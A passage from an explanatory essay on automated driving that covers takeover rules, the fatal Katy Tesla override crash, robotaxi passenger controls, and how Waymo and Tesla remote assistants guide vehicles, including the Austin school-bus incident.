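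The UN rules give a driver at least 10 seconds after a take-over request before the car may start a minimal risk manoeuvre, except after a severe failure. The car must make the request more insistent within 4 seconds. During the manoeuvre it should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The distances at the original speed cap of 60 km/h and at today's cap of 130 km/h are very different:

| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
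|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in 10 seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Further distance to stop at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total | 201 m | 524 m |

The higher cap took effect in January 2023. *UN R157* (2022), on the website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises four later supplements, the latest adopted in June 2025, and mentions no change to the cap or the 10 seconds. The June 2025 supplement allows ordinary lane changes only on roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of vehicles approaching from behind.

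The car must wait ten seconds for the driver to take over, but it may reach a hazard much sooner. For a planned event such as a motorway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough that it could still stop in time if nobody responded. For an unplanned event such as a load falling from a lorry, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. A car travelling at 130 km/h that detects a blocked lane 250 m ahead will reach it in 7 seconds unless it brakes. The car must then brake by itself, because the rules require it to be able to stop for a blocked lane at any speed it operates at. Someone who takes 25 seconds to look up from a book should therefore still be safe if the car has detected the obstacle.

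### Getting the car back under control

*Transition to manual*, a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over from the automation. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 1.3 km in 35 seconds. An override that avoids one hazard can therefore leave the driver poorly prepared for the next, especially if they have swerved and don't know what is in the lane beside them.

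The UN rules are meant to make the change of control clear. To switch off a Level 3 system through the driving controls, the driver must steer, brake or accelerate while holding the steering wheel. The force needed to override the steering depends partly on whether the driver is attentive, so that accidentally bumping the wheel does not steer the car into the next lane. Once the system is off, it may not hand over to another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed, but it may reduce its steering assistance gradually while the driver gets used to steering again.

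Drivers of supervised cars can take over the speed without taking over the steering. In a Tesla using FSD, pressing the brake cancels the system. Pressing the accelerator gives the driver control of the speed while the software continues to steer, according to the criminal complaint described in Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home*. This may be convenient for a driver who wants a little more speed to join a motorway, but the driver has to remember which of two similar foot movements turns off the automated steering.

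### Full throttle in Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (FSD), then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was doing more than 70 mph (113 km/h) when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit. The weather was clear, the road was dry and it was still light. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

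The complaint gives more detail, but a court has yet to test its allegations. It alleges that the driver had already used the accelerator to take the car through a stop sign. As the car began a left turn towards his next delivery, he pressed the pedal again and the car went straight on. He held the pedal down fully for about six seconds and did not touch the brake in the final minute. Investigators found no mechanical fault. They found searches such as "Tesla fsd too timid" on his phone. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July.

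The driver said he had passed out, but hospital tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack. The woman's family has sued him and Tesla, which it accuses of defective design, according to Engadget's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash*.

Accounts differ on what the software was doing just before the crash. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) states that the acceleration disabled FSD. The NTSB reports on its page only that the driver overrode it. If the accelerator affects only speed, as the complaint explains, it is unclear why the steering wheel moved from a left turn to straight ahead as the driver pressed harder. He may have turned the wheel, or the software may have straightened it because the car was now going too fast to make the turn. The car's data should show which. The answer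 matters for design because, if the software was still steering, it had to find a path at a speed that its planner would never have chosen.

At 73 mph, the speed given in the complaint, the car had almost six times the kinetic energy it would have had at the speed limit. The driver's override made the car go faster, and nothing in the car's design prevented it.

### Whether a car should refuse an override

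The UN rules for Level 3 already allow the car to refuse some driver inputs. Their introduction states that the driver can always override the system, but a later clause lets the car reduce or ignore an input that it detects would cause an imminent risk of collision. The car may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed. A driver who brakes harder than the system overrides its speed control. Accelerating may also override it, but only while the system still meets the regulation, and a firm press on either pedal triggers a take-over request. In May 2026, Britain proposed replacing "override" with "deactivate" in the introduction, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). That would remove the contradiction about overriding, though the car can delay deactivation as well.

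No such limit seems to have held back the Level 2 car in Katy. The argument for one is that it would work whatever the cause of the input. A driver may be reckless, unconscious or pressing the accelerator in the belief that it is the brake, and in each case a car that could not be driven at 73 mph towards a house would do less harm. The car could also detect the problem immediately, since it already measures its speed and the position of the pedal.

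One argument against such a limit is that the car may be wrong. A driver may need to accelerate off a level crossing or out of the path of a skidding lorry, and the software may not detect the danger. A limit tied to the posted speed would also be wrong whenever the car had the wrong speed limit, as it often did in the Brussels test. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software that relied on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts, and 346 people died. The law also holds a Level 2 driver responsible for the car, which is hard to defend as fair if the car can override the driver's commands. Finally, a driver could do the same thing in a car with no automation, so a limit that applied only while FSD was on would address a small part of the problem.

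The override threshold can be turned round to show where a limit makes sense. A car should refuse an input when the chance that the driver is wrong exceeds

$\frac{C_r}{C_r + C_o}$

where $C_r$ is the cost of refusing a justified input and $C_o$ the cost of obeying a mistaken one. For the brake, refusing a justified input might cost 100 and obeying a needless one 1. The car would have to be 99% sure that the driver was wrong, so in practice it should almost always obey. For full throttle at the end of a 30 mph street, obeying a mistake can kill someone, and good reasons for the input are very rare. If both errors cost the same, the car needs to be only 50% sure.

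This favours a narrow limit on the accelerator. The car could prevent the driver from going far above the speed limit when its cameras show that the road ends or is blocked, while always letting the driver brake. It could require a second deliberate action before accelerating further, and apply stricter limits if the monitoring camera shows that the driver's eyes are closed. The driver could still accelerate briefly in an emergency, but could not hold full throttle for six seconds.

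Tesla could use the data it has from its cars to estimate how often such a limit would get in the way. It could find every full press of the accelerator with FSD engaged, then count how many had an obvious purpose, such as joining a motorway, and how many happened on a residential street where the road was about to end. Regulators could ask for those counts before deciding whether to require a limit.

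## What passengers without driving controls can do

The driver in Katy could override his car with the accelerator. A robotaxi passenger must keep off the pedals, if there are any, and can only send the car requests. The best-documented requests are those available to Waymo passengers. Waymo gives more than a million driverless rides a month, according to its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a January filing that contains its updated Passenger Safety Plan. California's regulator approved the plan, with a supplement, on 14 August (CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

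The table draws on two Waymo help pages current in spring 2026, *In-car features* and *Fully autonomous FAQs*, and on company statements in The Daily Dot and Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*.

| What the passenger does | What happens next | What the passenger does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the destination or adds a stop | The car changes course | The route to the new address |
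| Taps "Pull over" | The car looks for a safe spot and stops there, unless the passenger cancels. Support may call in to check on them | When and where it stops |
| Contacts Support | An agent talks to them | The driving |
| Calls 911 through the app | Support also gets an urgent notification | How soon help arrives |
| Pulls the door handle twice | The first pull unlocks the door and the second opens it | Whether the car has stopped in a good place |

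Waymo does not promise to pull over within any set time when a passenger asks. The car can keep driving until it finds a safe spot, and on a short trip a long delay has the same effect as a refusal.

None of these requests changes the car's speed. The car works out its own route, and passengers cannot reject it. The most they can do is add a stop and hope the new route suits them better. They can also send Waymo feedback on driving and routing, but this does not instruct the car. The January plan adds a way for passengers to sound the horn, presumably to help them find the car.

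In Waymo's newer Ojai vehicle, passengers can ask Google's Gemini assistant to pull the car over. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) explains that Gemini otherwise has no control over movement or routing and no access to real-time driving data. It therefore can't use live data to explain why the car just braked. Passengers of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, can reach a support representative by pressing an emergency call button above their seats, on the screen or in the app.

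### A request and a command

A brake pedal slows the car as soon and as hard as the driver presses, whereas a request to "pull over" lets the car choose when and where to stop. The difference matters most on a motorway. Suppose a robotaxi stops suddenly in its lane and a lorry behind it swerves out of the way, so that the next driver first sees the stopped car from 60 m. At 105 km/h, that driver needs 90 m to stop on a dry road, assuming a 1-second reaction time and braking at 7 m/s², and would hit the robotaxi at about 74 km/h. Continuing to the next exit would be much safer unless the robotaxi had a serious fault.

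The rule for refusing a driver's override also works for a passenger's request to stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that refusing a justified request does 100 units of harm. If a needless stop in a live motorway lane does 50 units, the car should refuse when the stop is more than 67% likely to be needless. At the kerb of a quiet street, where a needless stop might do 1 unit of harm, the car should stop unless the stop is 99% likely to be needless. The car can therefore reasonably stop at once on the quiet street but drive on for a minute on the motorway.

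Passengers may also think the car has stopped somewhere unsafe. Futurism's *Pump the Brakes* describes a video in which a group argues with a support agent from inside a Waymo parked on a ramp of MoPac, a highway in Austin, Texas. A message on the screen told them to get out while a voice announced each passing vehicle, and the agent said that Support could not "just physically move the cars". Waymo told The Daily Dot that the passengers had themselves pressed the button to pull over, that the car had stopped beside a 30 mph road with a sidewalk, and that they could have left at any time. Whichever description of the road is right, the passengers needed a way to ask for a different stopping place.

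### Too fast on the motorway

Suppose a passenger is in a robotaxi doing 105 km/h in heavy rain and wants it to do 90. The next exit is 3 km away. She has three options, and none of them directly lowers the speed:

- If she taps "Pull over", the car may stop on the hard shoulder, next to fast traffic. If it waits for the exit instead, she spends another 103 seconds at the speed that frightened her.
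- If she changes the destination to an address beside the exit, the car should leave the motorway there. It may rejoin the motorway when she enters her original destination again.
- If she calls Support, an agent can talk to her, but she still has no speed setting to change.

A passenger who wants the car to drive at 90 km/h instead of 105 is asking for a small change. It adds 57 seconds over 10 km and, on a wet road where the car can brake at 4 m/s², shortens the stopping distance from 135 m to 103 m. The car may already have allowed for the rain somewhat, since Waymo states in its filing that its system tends to slow down as rain gets heavier or fog gets denser. If so, telling the passenger might be enough to reassure her.

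After a motorway ride in May 2026, a passenger posted that his Waymo had driven through cones, swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police, and that he "felt utterly helpless". The Miami Herald's *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip Turned Terrifying* adds that the car had entered a closed road and that a remote operator reportedly intervened. This account comes mainly from one passenger, but Waymo did pause its freeway service. If the road was closed, the usual argument against stopping immediately was much weaker, since few cars would have been coming up behind.

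### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that people want more say than robotaxis give them. In *I don't like things where I do not have control*, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) asked 206 licensed drivers to imagine sitting in the driver's seat of an automated car and showed them computer-generated pictures of two scenes. In one, another car cut in dangerously on a busy highway. In the other, the automated car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty street before a school came into view. Participants chose what they would do, from letting the car drive to taking control. Some saw a display with a lot of information about what the car was processing, and others saw very little.

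People who trusted the car more also left more of the driving to it (correlation 0.58). Someone who trusted the car on the highway usually trusted it on the street too. But how much control a person kept on the highway did not predict at all how much they kept on the street. A single control setting chosen at sign-up would therefore fit many people badly.

The results are preliminary. The paper reports that the amount of information affected trust, but does not give the size or direction of the effect. Participants also rated comfort, but the paper does not report those results. One person took over because "20 km/h is too slow", apparently after the school had appeared.

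Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, asked 126 licensed drivers, most of them in Germany, how much a car should do by itself. On their scale, 1 means the car only makes a suggestion, 2 means it acts after the person approves, and 4 means it simply acts. The average answer was 1.48 for overtaking and 1.72 for navigation, whereas a robotaxi operates at 4 for both.

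People stated these preferences while thinking about cars they drive themselves. Observed behaviour looks different. Waymo's passengers take more than a million rides a month without approving any overtaking manoeuvres. But they chose to ride in a robotaxi, and nobody offered them one with more control, so their behaviour shows that they accept the arrangement but not that they prefer it.

### Guessing what a passenger wants

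A taxi driver who sees a passenger grip the seat may slow down. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?*, tried to give software a similar ability. They used questionnaires and interviews to collect 1,120 descriptions of trips from 226 adults, covering what each person wanted, felt and did. A language model then made a slightly altered copy of each description to provide more training examples.

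The researchers trained a small language model to work in two steps. It first infers the passenger's goal, urgency, physical or emotional condition, travel preference and risk tolerance. It then uses these to choose a destination and an aggressive, standard or conservative driving style. On 240 real descriptions that it had not seen in training, it chose the right style 85% of the time, compared with 81% for a version that skipped the first step.

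The test was also easier than the same task would be in a car. The model was given people's own accounts of their feelings, whereas a robotaxi would have to infer feelings from a face in a dark cabin or a few words. The dataset included no observations of people on real rides.

Wrong guesses about what a passenger wants also differ in how much harm they do. Wrongly assuming that a passenger wants a gentler ride makes them a little late, but wrongly assuming that they are in a hurry exposes them and people crossing the road to risks they never asked for. A car could therefore switch to gentler driving immediately but require the passenger's confirmation before hurrying, and stay within a fixed cap on risk in either case. Most people in simulator studies of driving style preferred gentle driving.

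### When the car should speak

A car that explains its actions can reassure passengers, but it can also annoy them. In *When 2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people aged 19 to 30 in the passenger seat of a virtual-reality car. The participants watched the road or used a phone while the car dealt with six kinds of event, such as a pedestrian crossing or a blocked drop-off point. In one version of the ride, the car spoke at every event. In the other, it followed a plan the researchers had fixed in advance. It spoke at once about an approaching emergency vehicle, waited 20 seconds before reporting a delay or a blocked drop-off, and stayed silent about the other three kinds of event.

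| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Spoke at every event | Spoke selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |

Selective speech interrupted people much less without changing their average trust. The drop in usefulness ratings came from the silent events, where participants had to rate a message they never heard. Waiting 20 seconds did not significantly change usefulness ratings.

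However, one participant said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". People who distrusted automated cars before the experiment viewed the selective version less favourably, so letting passengers choose how much the car says would suit them better than one plan for everyone. Participants' pupils also widened more when the car stayed silent at the pedestrian crossing and the roadworks, which may mean that they were more tense or concentrating harder. This was the only measure that did not depend on their opinions.

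### When the car stops by itself

Passengers need a message most when the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. The experiment did not include such a manoeuvre. The nearest comparison is probably the message about an emergency vehicle, which participants rated 5.9 out of 7 for usefulness and which interrupted them very little.

Waymo warned passengers in a 2024 help page that the car might pull over or stop in the road if its system determined that was safest. It told them to keep their seat belts on, stay inside and contact Support. Under Waymo's 2026 rules, passengers must also stay belted in during an emergency, unless they urgently need to get out, and follow instructions from the screen or Support agents. The screens show spoken trip updates as text for passengers who are deaf or hard of hearing, according to Waymo's *Accessibility features*. If the trip cannot continue, an agent can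 arrange another Waymo.

A passenger could easily confuse a minimal risk manoeuvre with a requested stop, because the car stops at the side of the road in both cases. After a requested stop the passenger is free to get out, but after a minimal risk manoeuvre they should normally stay in. On the MoPac ramp, passengers saw an on-screen instruction to leave while the voice message warned them about traffic. A better message would give the reason for the stop and one instruction, such as "The car has a fault and is stopping. Stay in your seat with your belt on."

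### Asleep in the back seat

Even a clear message can't help a passenger who is asleep. Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo during a six-minute trip in Los Angeles. A remote assistant couldn't wake him through the speakers and called 911, and firefighters woke him nearly an hour after the trip had ended. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) reports 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months in Austin. Austin officials put San Francisco's total for 2025 at 250. Only about 3% of the Austin calls led to a hospital trip.

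The true number of sleeping passengers must be higher, because these figures exclude everyone who woke up on arrival or answered the assistant. The share of rides with a sleeping passenger is unknown because the companies publish no statistics.

The sleepers were not misusing the service, since a driverless car does not need its passengers to be awake. Waymo has shown a car at a Mothers Against Drunk Driving event with a decal urging people to designate a driver. A company that offers rides home to people who have been drinking cannot count on them to notice when the car is going too fast.

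### How much control to give

The first argument for giving passengers more control is that they bear some of the risk of a speed they did not consent to. In an ordinary taxi, they could ask the driver to slow down. Discomfort also matters, even when the car is driving safely. Passengers sometimes have information the car lacks, too. In May 2026, Benzinga reported a warning from NHTSA about a fault that could lead Waymo's cars to drive onto flooded roads. A passenger who saw water ahead would want the car to stop well before reaching it. A car that continued at 80 km/h for 20 seconds while looking for a stopping place would travel 444 m in that time.

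The case for giving passengers less control is that they make mistakes, and some would misuse it. The survey participant who found 20 km/h too slow might have sped up beside a school. Neuman (2026) describes in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* how Waymo disabled a car and alerted police because two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking and shooting toy guns from it. The passengers in Jalopnik's report understandably wanted to get away from people outside the car who had threatened them, but a car that obeyed a command to drive could run over someone standing in front of it.

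Most of these dangers come from letting passengers make the car go faster, or stop or set off at once. Asking the car to go slower is much less dangerous, so robotaxis should let passengers do this. The car could move to a slower lane and then slow down by up to 15 km/h, as long as this did not obstruct other traffic. Passengers should also be able to refuse motorways before a trip, when the only drawback is a longer ride. A "Stop now" button is harder to justify on a fast road, but the car could respond to it by slowing down and telling the passenger where it will stop.

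An operator could test the slower setting by offering it to a randomly chosen half of its passengers and measuring how often they used it, how much time it added, and how often drivers behind had to brake. This would provide evidence of what passengers do on real rides, which the surveys and simulators cannot provide.

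## How remote operators guide and supervise vehicles

Staff in a distant office can tell a robotaxi to drive over an empty bag blocking its lane, which a passenger has no way to do even if they can see that the bag is empty. In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how these staff work, and he later published the replies. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the staff who support Aurora's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, whereas Waymo's assistants deal with a car only when the car sends a request.

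### From a question to a movement

Waymo's letter to Markey, dated 17 February 2026, describes remote assistance in enough detail to trace a request:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free assistant who has a certificate for that type of question. The assistant looks at the scene through the car's cameras.
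3. The assistant answers the question or suggests a path around an obstacle. On average, this takes "a matter of seconds" from the moment the car sends the request.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect at that moment. It can follow the advice, delay it or reject it.
5. The car moves, and the assistant returns to a pool to wait for a request from any other car.

The car stays in control throughout. According to Waymo, the car resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an assistant has answered.

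The car has to check a remote assistant's advice because the scene can change while the assistant thinks. A car approaching at 50 km/h covers 69 m in 5 seconds, so a gap that was there when the assistant looked may have closed. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

A remote assistant can trade time against risk without operating the car's controls. Motional's letter gives the example of a car that is held up in a crowded pick-up area, stops, and sends the assistant a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest two consecutive lane changes to get past the blockage instead of waiting for it to clear. By suggesting the lane changes, the assistant decides that the car should pass, but the car still decides which gap in the traffic is large enough.

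Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, list four forms of assistance that other researchers have described. The remote operator can correct what the car has perceived, help it plan a path, place waypoints for it to follow, or give it a complete trajectory. Giving a trajectory leaves the car much less to decide than correcting its perception, for example by identifying an object as an empty bag.

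### Driving from a distance

In remote driving, the remote operator steers, accelerates and brakes. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) propose distinguishing it from remote assistance by how the vehicle's software processes the operator's input. When a remote assistant identifies an object as a bag, the software's planner uses that information but still chooses the speed, whereas it has no choice to make when a remote driver presses the brake. Some actions, such as ordering a vehicle to stop safely or releasing it to continue, don't fit either category well.

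Remote drivers see delayed images, and their commands reach the car late. The table shows how far a car travels during some of the delays companies have reported. None of these companies drives its cars remotely at normal traffic speeds, so the last two columns are hypothetical.

| Delay | At 2 mph (3 km/h) | At 10 mph (16 km/h) | At 50 km/h | At 105 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 ms (Waymo, US centres, one way) | 0.1 m | 0.7 m | 2.1 m | 4.4 m |
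| 250 ms (Waymo, centres abroad, one way) | 0.2 m | 1.1 m | 3.5 m | 7.3 m |
| 380 ms (Motional, both ways) | 0.3 m | 1.7 m | 5.3 m | 11.1 m |
| 500 ms (May Mobility, worst case, one way) | 0.4 m | 2.2 m | 6.9 m | 14.6 m |

Motional's 380 ms figure comes from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The figure includes 300 ms for images to reach the assistant and 80 ms for an instruction to come back. Both delays postpone a remote driver's braking. In the opening example, a driver on board at 50 km/h barely stops in time for an obstacle 27.7 m ahead. A remote driver with the same reaction time and a 380 ms delay would hit it at about 31 km/h.

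Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit on delay for remote assistance. There may be no single limit, because the effect of a delay depends on the task. When a stationary car sends a request to identify an object, a person takes several seconds to look and answer, so the extra tenth of a second it takes to reach someone in the Philippines hardly matters. It would matter if the person had to prevent a crash, but Waymo states that its requests are not designed for that.

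Hans and Walter argue that remote driving is better than remote assistance for long stretches of roadworks. They say a remote driver can take over while the vehicle is moving and drive for miles without lane markings. An assistant can help only after the vehicle has stopped, which is awkward for a lorry on a motorway. They think remote assistance copes better with a weak network. Their argument is based on the features of each system, without measurements, and Hans works for Vay, which provides remote driving. Waymo's account differs from theirs on the need to stop, because it says its cars can send a question and keep driving.

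### Waymo's 2 mph and Tesla's 10

Waymo and Tesla both use remote operators mainly as advisers. Both also have a more direct way to move a stuck car, and Tesla's gives the operator more control. The table draws on letters from Waymo and Tesla. Tesla's letter is dated 26 March 2026.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Usual help | Answers questions and suggests paths | Gives advice, changes the path or destination, nudges the car a short way forwards or backwards |
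| Moving a stuck car | Can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, to clear a lane on a fast road | Can take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Use so far | Never outside training | "Rare cases", with no count |
| Location of staff | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin, Texas, and Palo Alto, California |

Tesla's operators can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, though Tesla's letter elsewhere describes the rule as starting from a standstill. The software must also check the connection and the car's condition before it grants access. Tesla says it has direct control so that it can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a field technician.

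A stuck car that a remote operator moves at a higher speed clears a junction sooner but takes longer to stop. If it has to travel 30 m to clear the junction, it needs about 34 seconds at 2 mph and 7 seconds at 10 mph. With a 1-second operator reaction time, a 0.3-second delay on the link and braking at 7 m/s², it needs 1.2 m to stop from 2 mph and 7.2 m from 10 mph. A pedestrian walking around the front of the car could easily be closer than 7 m.

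Under Waymo's usual approach, the car checks the person's advice. When a Tesla operator takes direct control, the automated driving system has usually already failed to handle the situation, so another safeguard has to catch the operator's mistakes. Tesla mentions limits on speed and acceleration but does not explain whether the car would still brake by itself for a pedestrian, which matters more than whether speed is limited to 8 or 10 mph.

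Waymo's tool also comes close to remote driving, because a person who prompts a car forward at a fixed steering angle chooses both its speed and its direction. Waymo says it has never used the tool. Whether this counts as remote driving matters less at the tool's 2 mph limit, because the car can stop within about a metre.

### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was driving east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, which has a 35 mph limit and no central divider. A school bus facing the other way had stopped to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. The weather was clear and it was daylight. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account:

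1. The Waymo stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

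In total, six vehicles passed the bus. There was no crash.

The Waymo was operating correctly when it sent the question, and it broke the law after a remote assistant answered. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause or published what the assistant saw, how long the answer took, or how the car's software used the answer. The explanations below are therefore possibilities.

The question's wording may have contributed, because it covers both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could mean that it was some other kind of bus, that the lights were off, or that the assistant could see no lights. A clearer design would have the assistant confirm that the lights are off and the stop arms folded, and would include "I can't tell" as an answer. The car would then move only after someone had confirmed that it was safe.

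The remote assistant may have had a poor view of the bus, which was at least one lane away, with three cars passing between it and the Waymo. A still image can also miss flashing lights if it is taken while they are dark. But a stop arm sticks out where oncoming drivers can see it, and an assistant with a clear live view should have noticed two of them. Even with a clear view, an assistant who watches car after car drive past a bus may conclude that it isn't loading.

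Time pressure may also have contributed, though nobody has shown that it did. Waymo measures its assistants on both correctness and handling time, and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake. An assistant who joins from a pool sees only the current scene, not the car's approach. But there was little reason to hurry, because the Waymo had no passenger and a bus usually finishes loading within a minute or two.

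The car then accepted the answer. The companies all claim that their vehicles reject dangerous advice, and Senator Markey's office argues that this case casts doubt on the claim. The safeguard may not have covered this kind of mistake. A car can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because its sensors detect the cyclist, but a wrong answer about a bus's lights is harder to reject because the car requested help when its own perception was uncertain. Hans and Walter describe remote assistance as replacing the perception input while the rest of the software stays the same. If Waymo's software worked that way here, its planner would have treated the bus as an ordinary parked vehicle and the empty lane ahead as safe to use.

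A more cautious car would have combined the answer with its own estimate. Suppose the software puts the chance of active signals at 50%. Suppose also that assistants wrongly answer "No" for 2% of buses with active signals, and correctly answer "No" for 98% of the others. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

$\frac{0.5 \times 0.02}{0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.98} = 2\%$

If passing an active school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the override threshold is about 1%, so the car should keep waiting. A second "No" from another assistant would reduce the chance to 0.04% if the two mistakes were independent, but they would not be if both people had the same obstructed view.

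Markey's office also asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection supplied outdated images. Neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo requires all its assistants to hold a licence. The stop arms were still out as the car drove past, so even images a fraction of a second old would have shown them.

The case is relevant to NHTSA's November 2026 recall query into Waymos that pass school buses after first slowing or stopping. Waymo had said its software fix was complete by mid-November 2025, almost two months before the Austin incident. Austin's school district has recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal. NHTSA will look for the causes of the incidents that occurred after the fix. If wrong answers from remote assistants caused some of them, improving how the car recognises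 buses would help only by reducing how often it requests help. Neither agency has published how many of the other incidents involved an assistant.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. He points out that Waymo could have done more in the meantime. The company refused a request from Austin's school district to stop operating while school buses were running. It could also have kept its cars away from buses whose positions appear in online tracking apps. With either measure, Waymo would not have had to rely on someone answering the question correctly.

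### How many vehicles one person can help

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one person can look after. Robotics researchers, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, developed the idea in the early 2000s. A common version of the formula is

$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{time a vehicle runs unaided}}{\text{time each request takes}} + 1$

If a car runs for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes 1 minute, one person can help 21 cars. While the first car runs unaided, the person has time to help 20 others.

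Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its letter and to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about 43 cars per assistant. By the formula, a car must then run unaided for at least 42 times as long as a request takes, which is 21 minutes if a request takes 30 seconds.

This overstates the burden because many of the cars are parked or charging. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. At an average speed of 15 mph, a guess for city traffic, about 1,600 cars would be moving at once, or 23 per assistant. For the assistants to keep up, each car would have to drive unaided for at least 11 minutes between 30-second requests. But some of the 70 assistants handle collisions and talk to the police, which leaves fewer for ordinary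 questions.

The formula also assumes that requests arrive one after another without overlapping, so the assistant is always busy and no car ever waits. In practice requests overlap, and an assistant who was always busy would have a queue that kept growing. In 2008 Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell adapted the formula for operators of unmanned aircraft by adding the time vehicles spend waiting, which lowers the fan-out.

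Sharing assistants between all the cars solves much of this problem. If each assistant looks after a fixed group of cars and is busy half the time, about half of all requests have to wait. If all 70 assistants instead share the same total work in one pool, an average of 35 are busy, and chance typically moves that number up or down by about 6. All 70 would almost never be busy at once, provided the cars send their requests independently.

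### When many cars ask at once

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across a large part of the city. As a result, many cars met the same problem at once. Hundreds of Waymos stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* treats the outage as a sign of how much the cars rely on a good internet connection. On its blog that month, Waymo instead described a spike in requests from its cars, which created a backlog and delayed some answers. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. Waymo wrote that they had got through more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage.

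A rough calculation shows how quickly such a backlog forms. Suppose 500 cars are driving in the area without power. Each meets a dark signal after 2 minutes of driving and needs 30 seconds of an assistant's time. The fan-out is 2/0.5 + 1 = 5, so the 500 cars need 100 assistants. If 30 of the 70 on duty are busy with cars in other cities, the remaining 40 can answer 80 requests a minute. Each car then gets an answer once every 500/80 = 6.25 minutes. It spends 2 of those minutes driving and half a minute being helped, and waits for the other 3.75 minutes at a junction. (These figures are invented, apart from the 70 assistants.)

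A weekly average would not show this. Even if each car in the example had needed help only once an hour on the other days, it would have needed help every few minutes during the outage. The waiting cars also block others, including human drivers, so traffic gets worse while the assistants catch up.

Companies design their cars to stop safely if the connection fails or nobody answers, but this usual fallback does not help much either. One car stopped at the side of the road is a minor nuisance, but hundreds stopped in the same district can block a fire engine. In Austin, according to School Bus Fleet, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to stop to move a stalled Waymo.

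A robotaxi company can prepare for a surge in requests by having its cars ask for help less often. Cars could go through junctions where the traffic lights are out without asking for confirmation, which saves time but removes a check. One assistant could also look at a junction once and send the answer to every car approaching it. This would greatly reduce the work, but a wrong answer like the one in Austin would then go to dozens of cars. Zoox's letter describes a simpler precaution. The company monitors how busy its assistants are and, when necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or moves work to another centre. Taking cars off the road works well when demand for help rises gradually, but in a sudden power cut the cars already on the road still need help.

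### An amber border in Coventry

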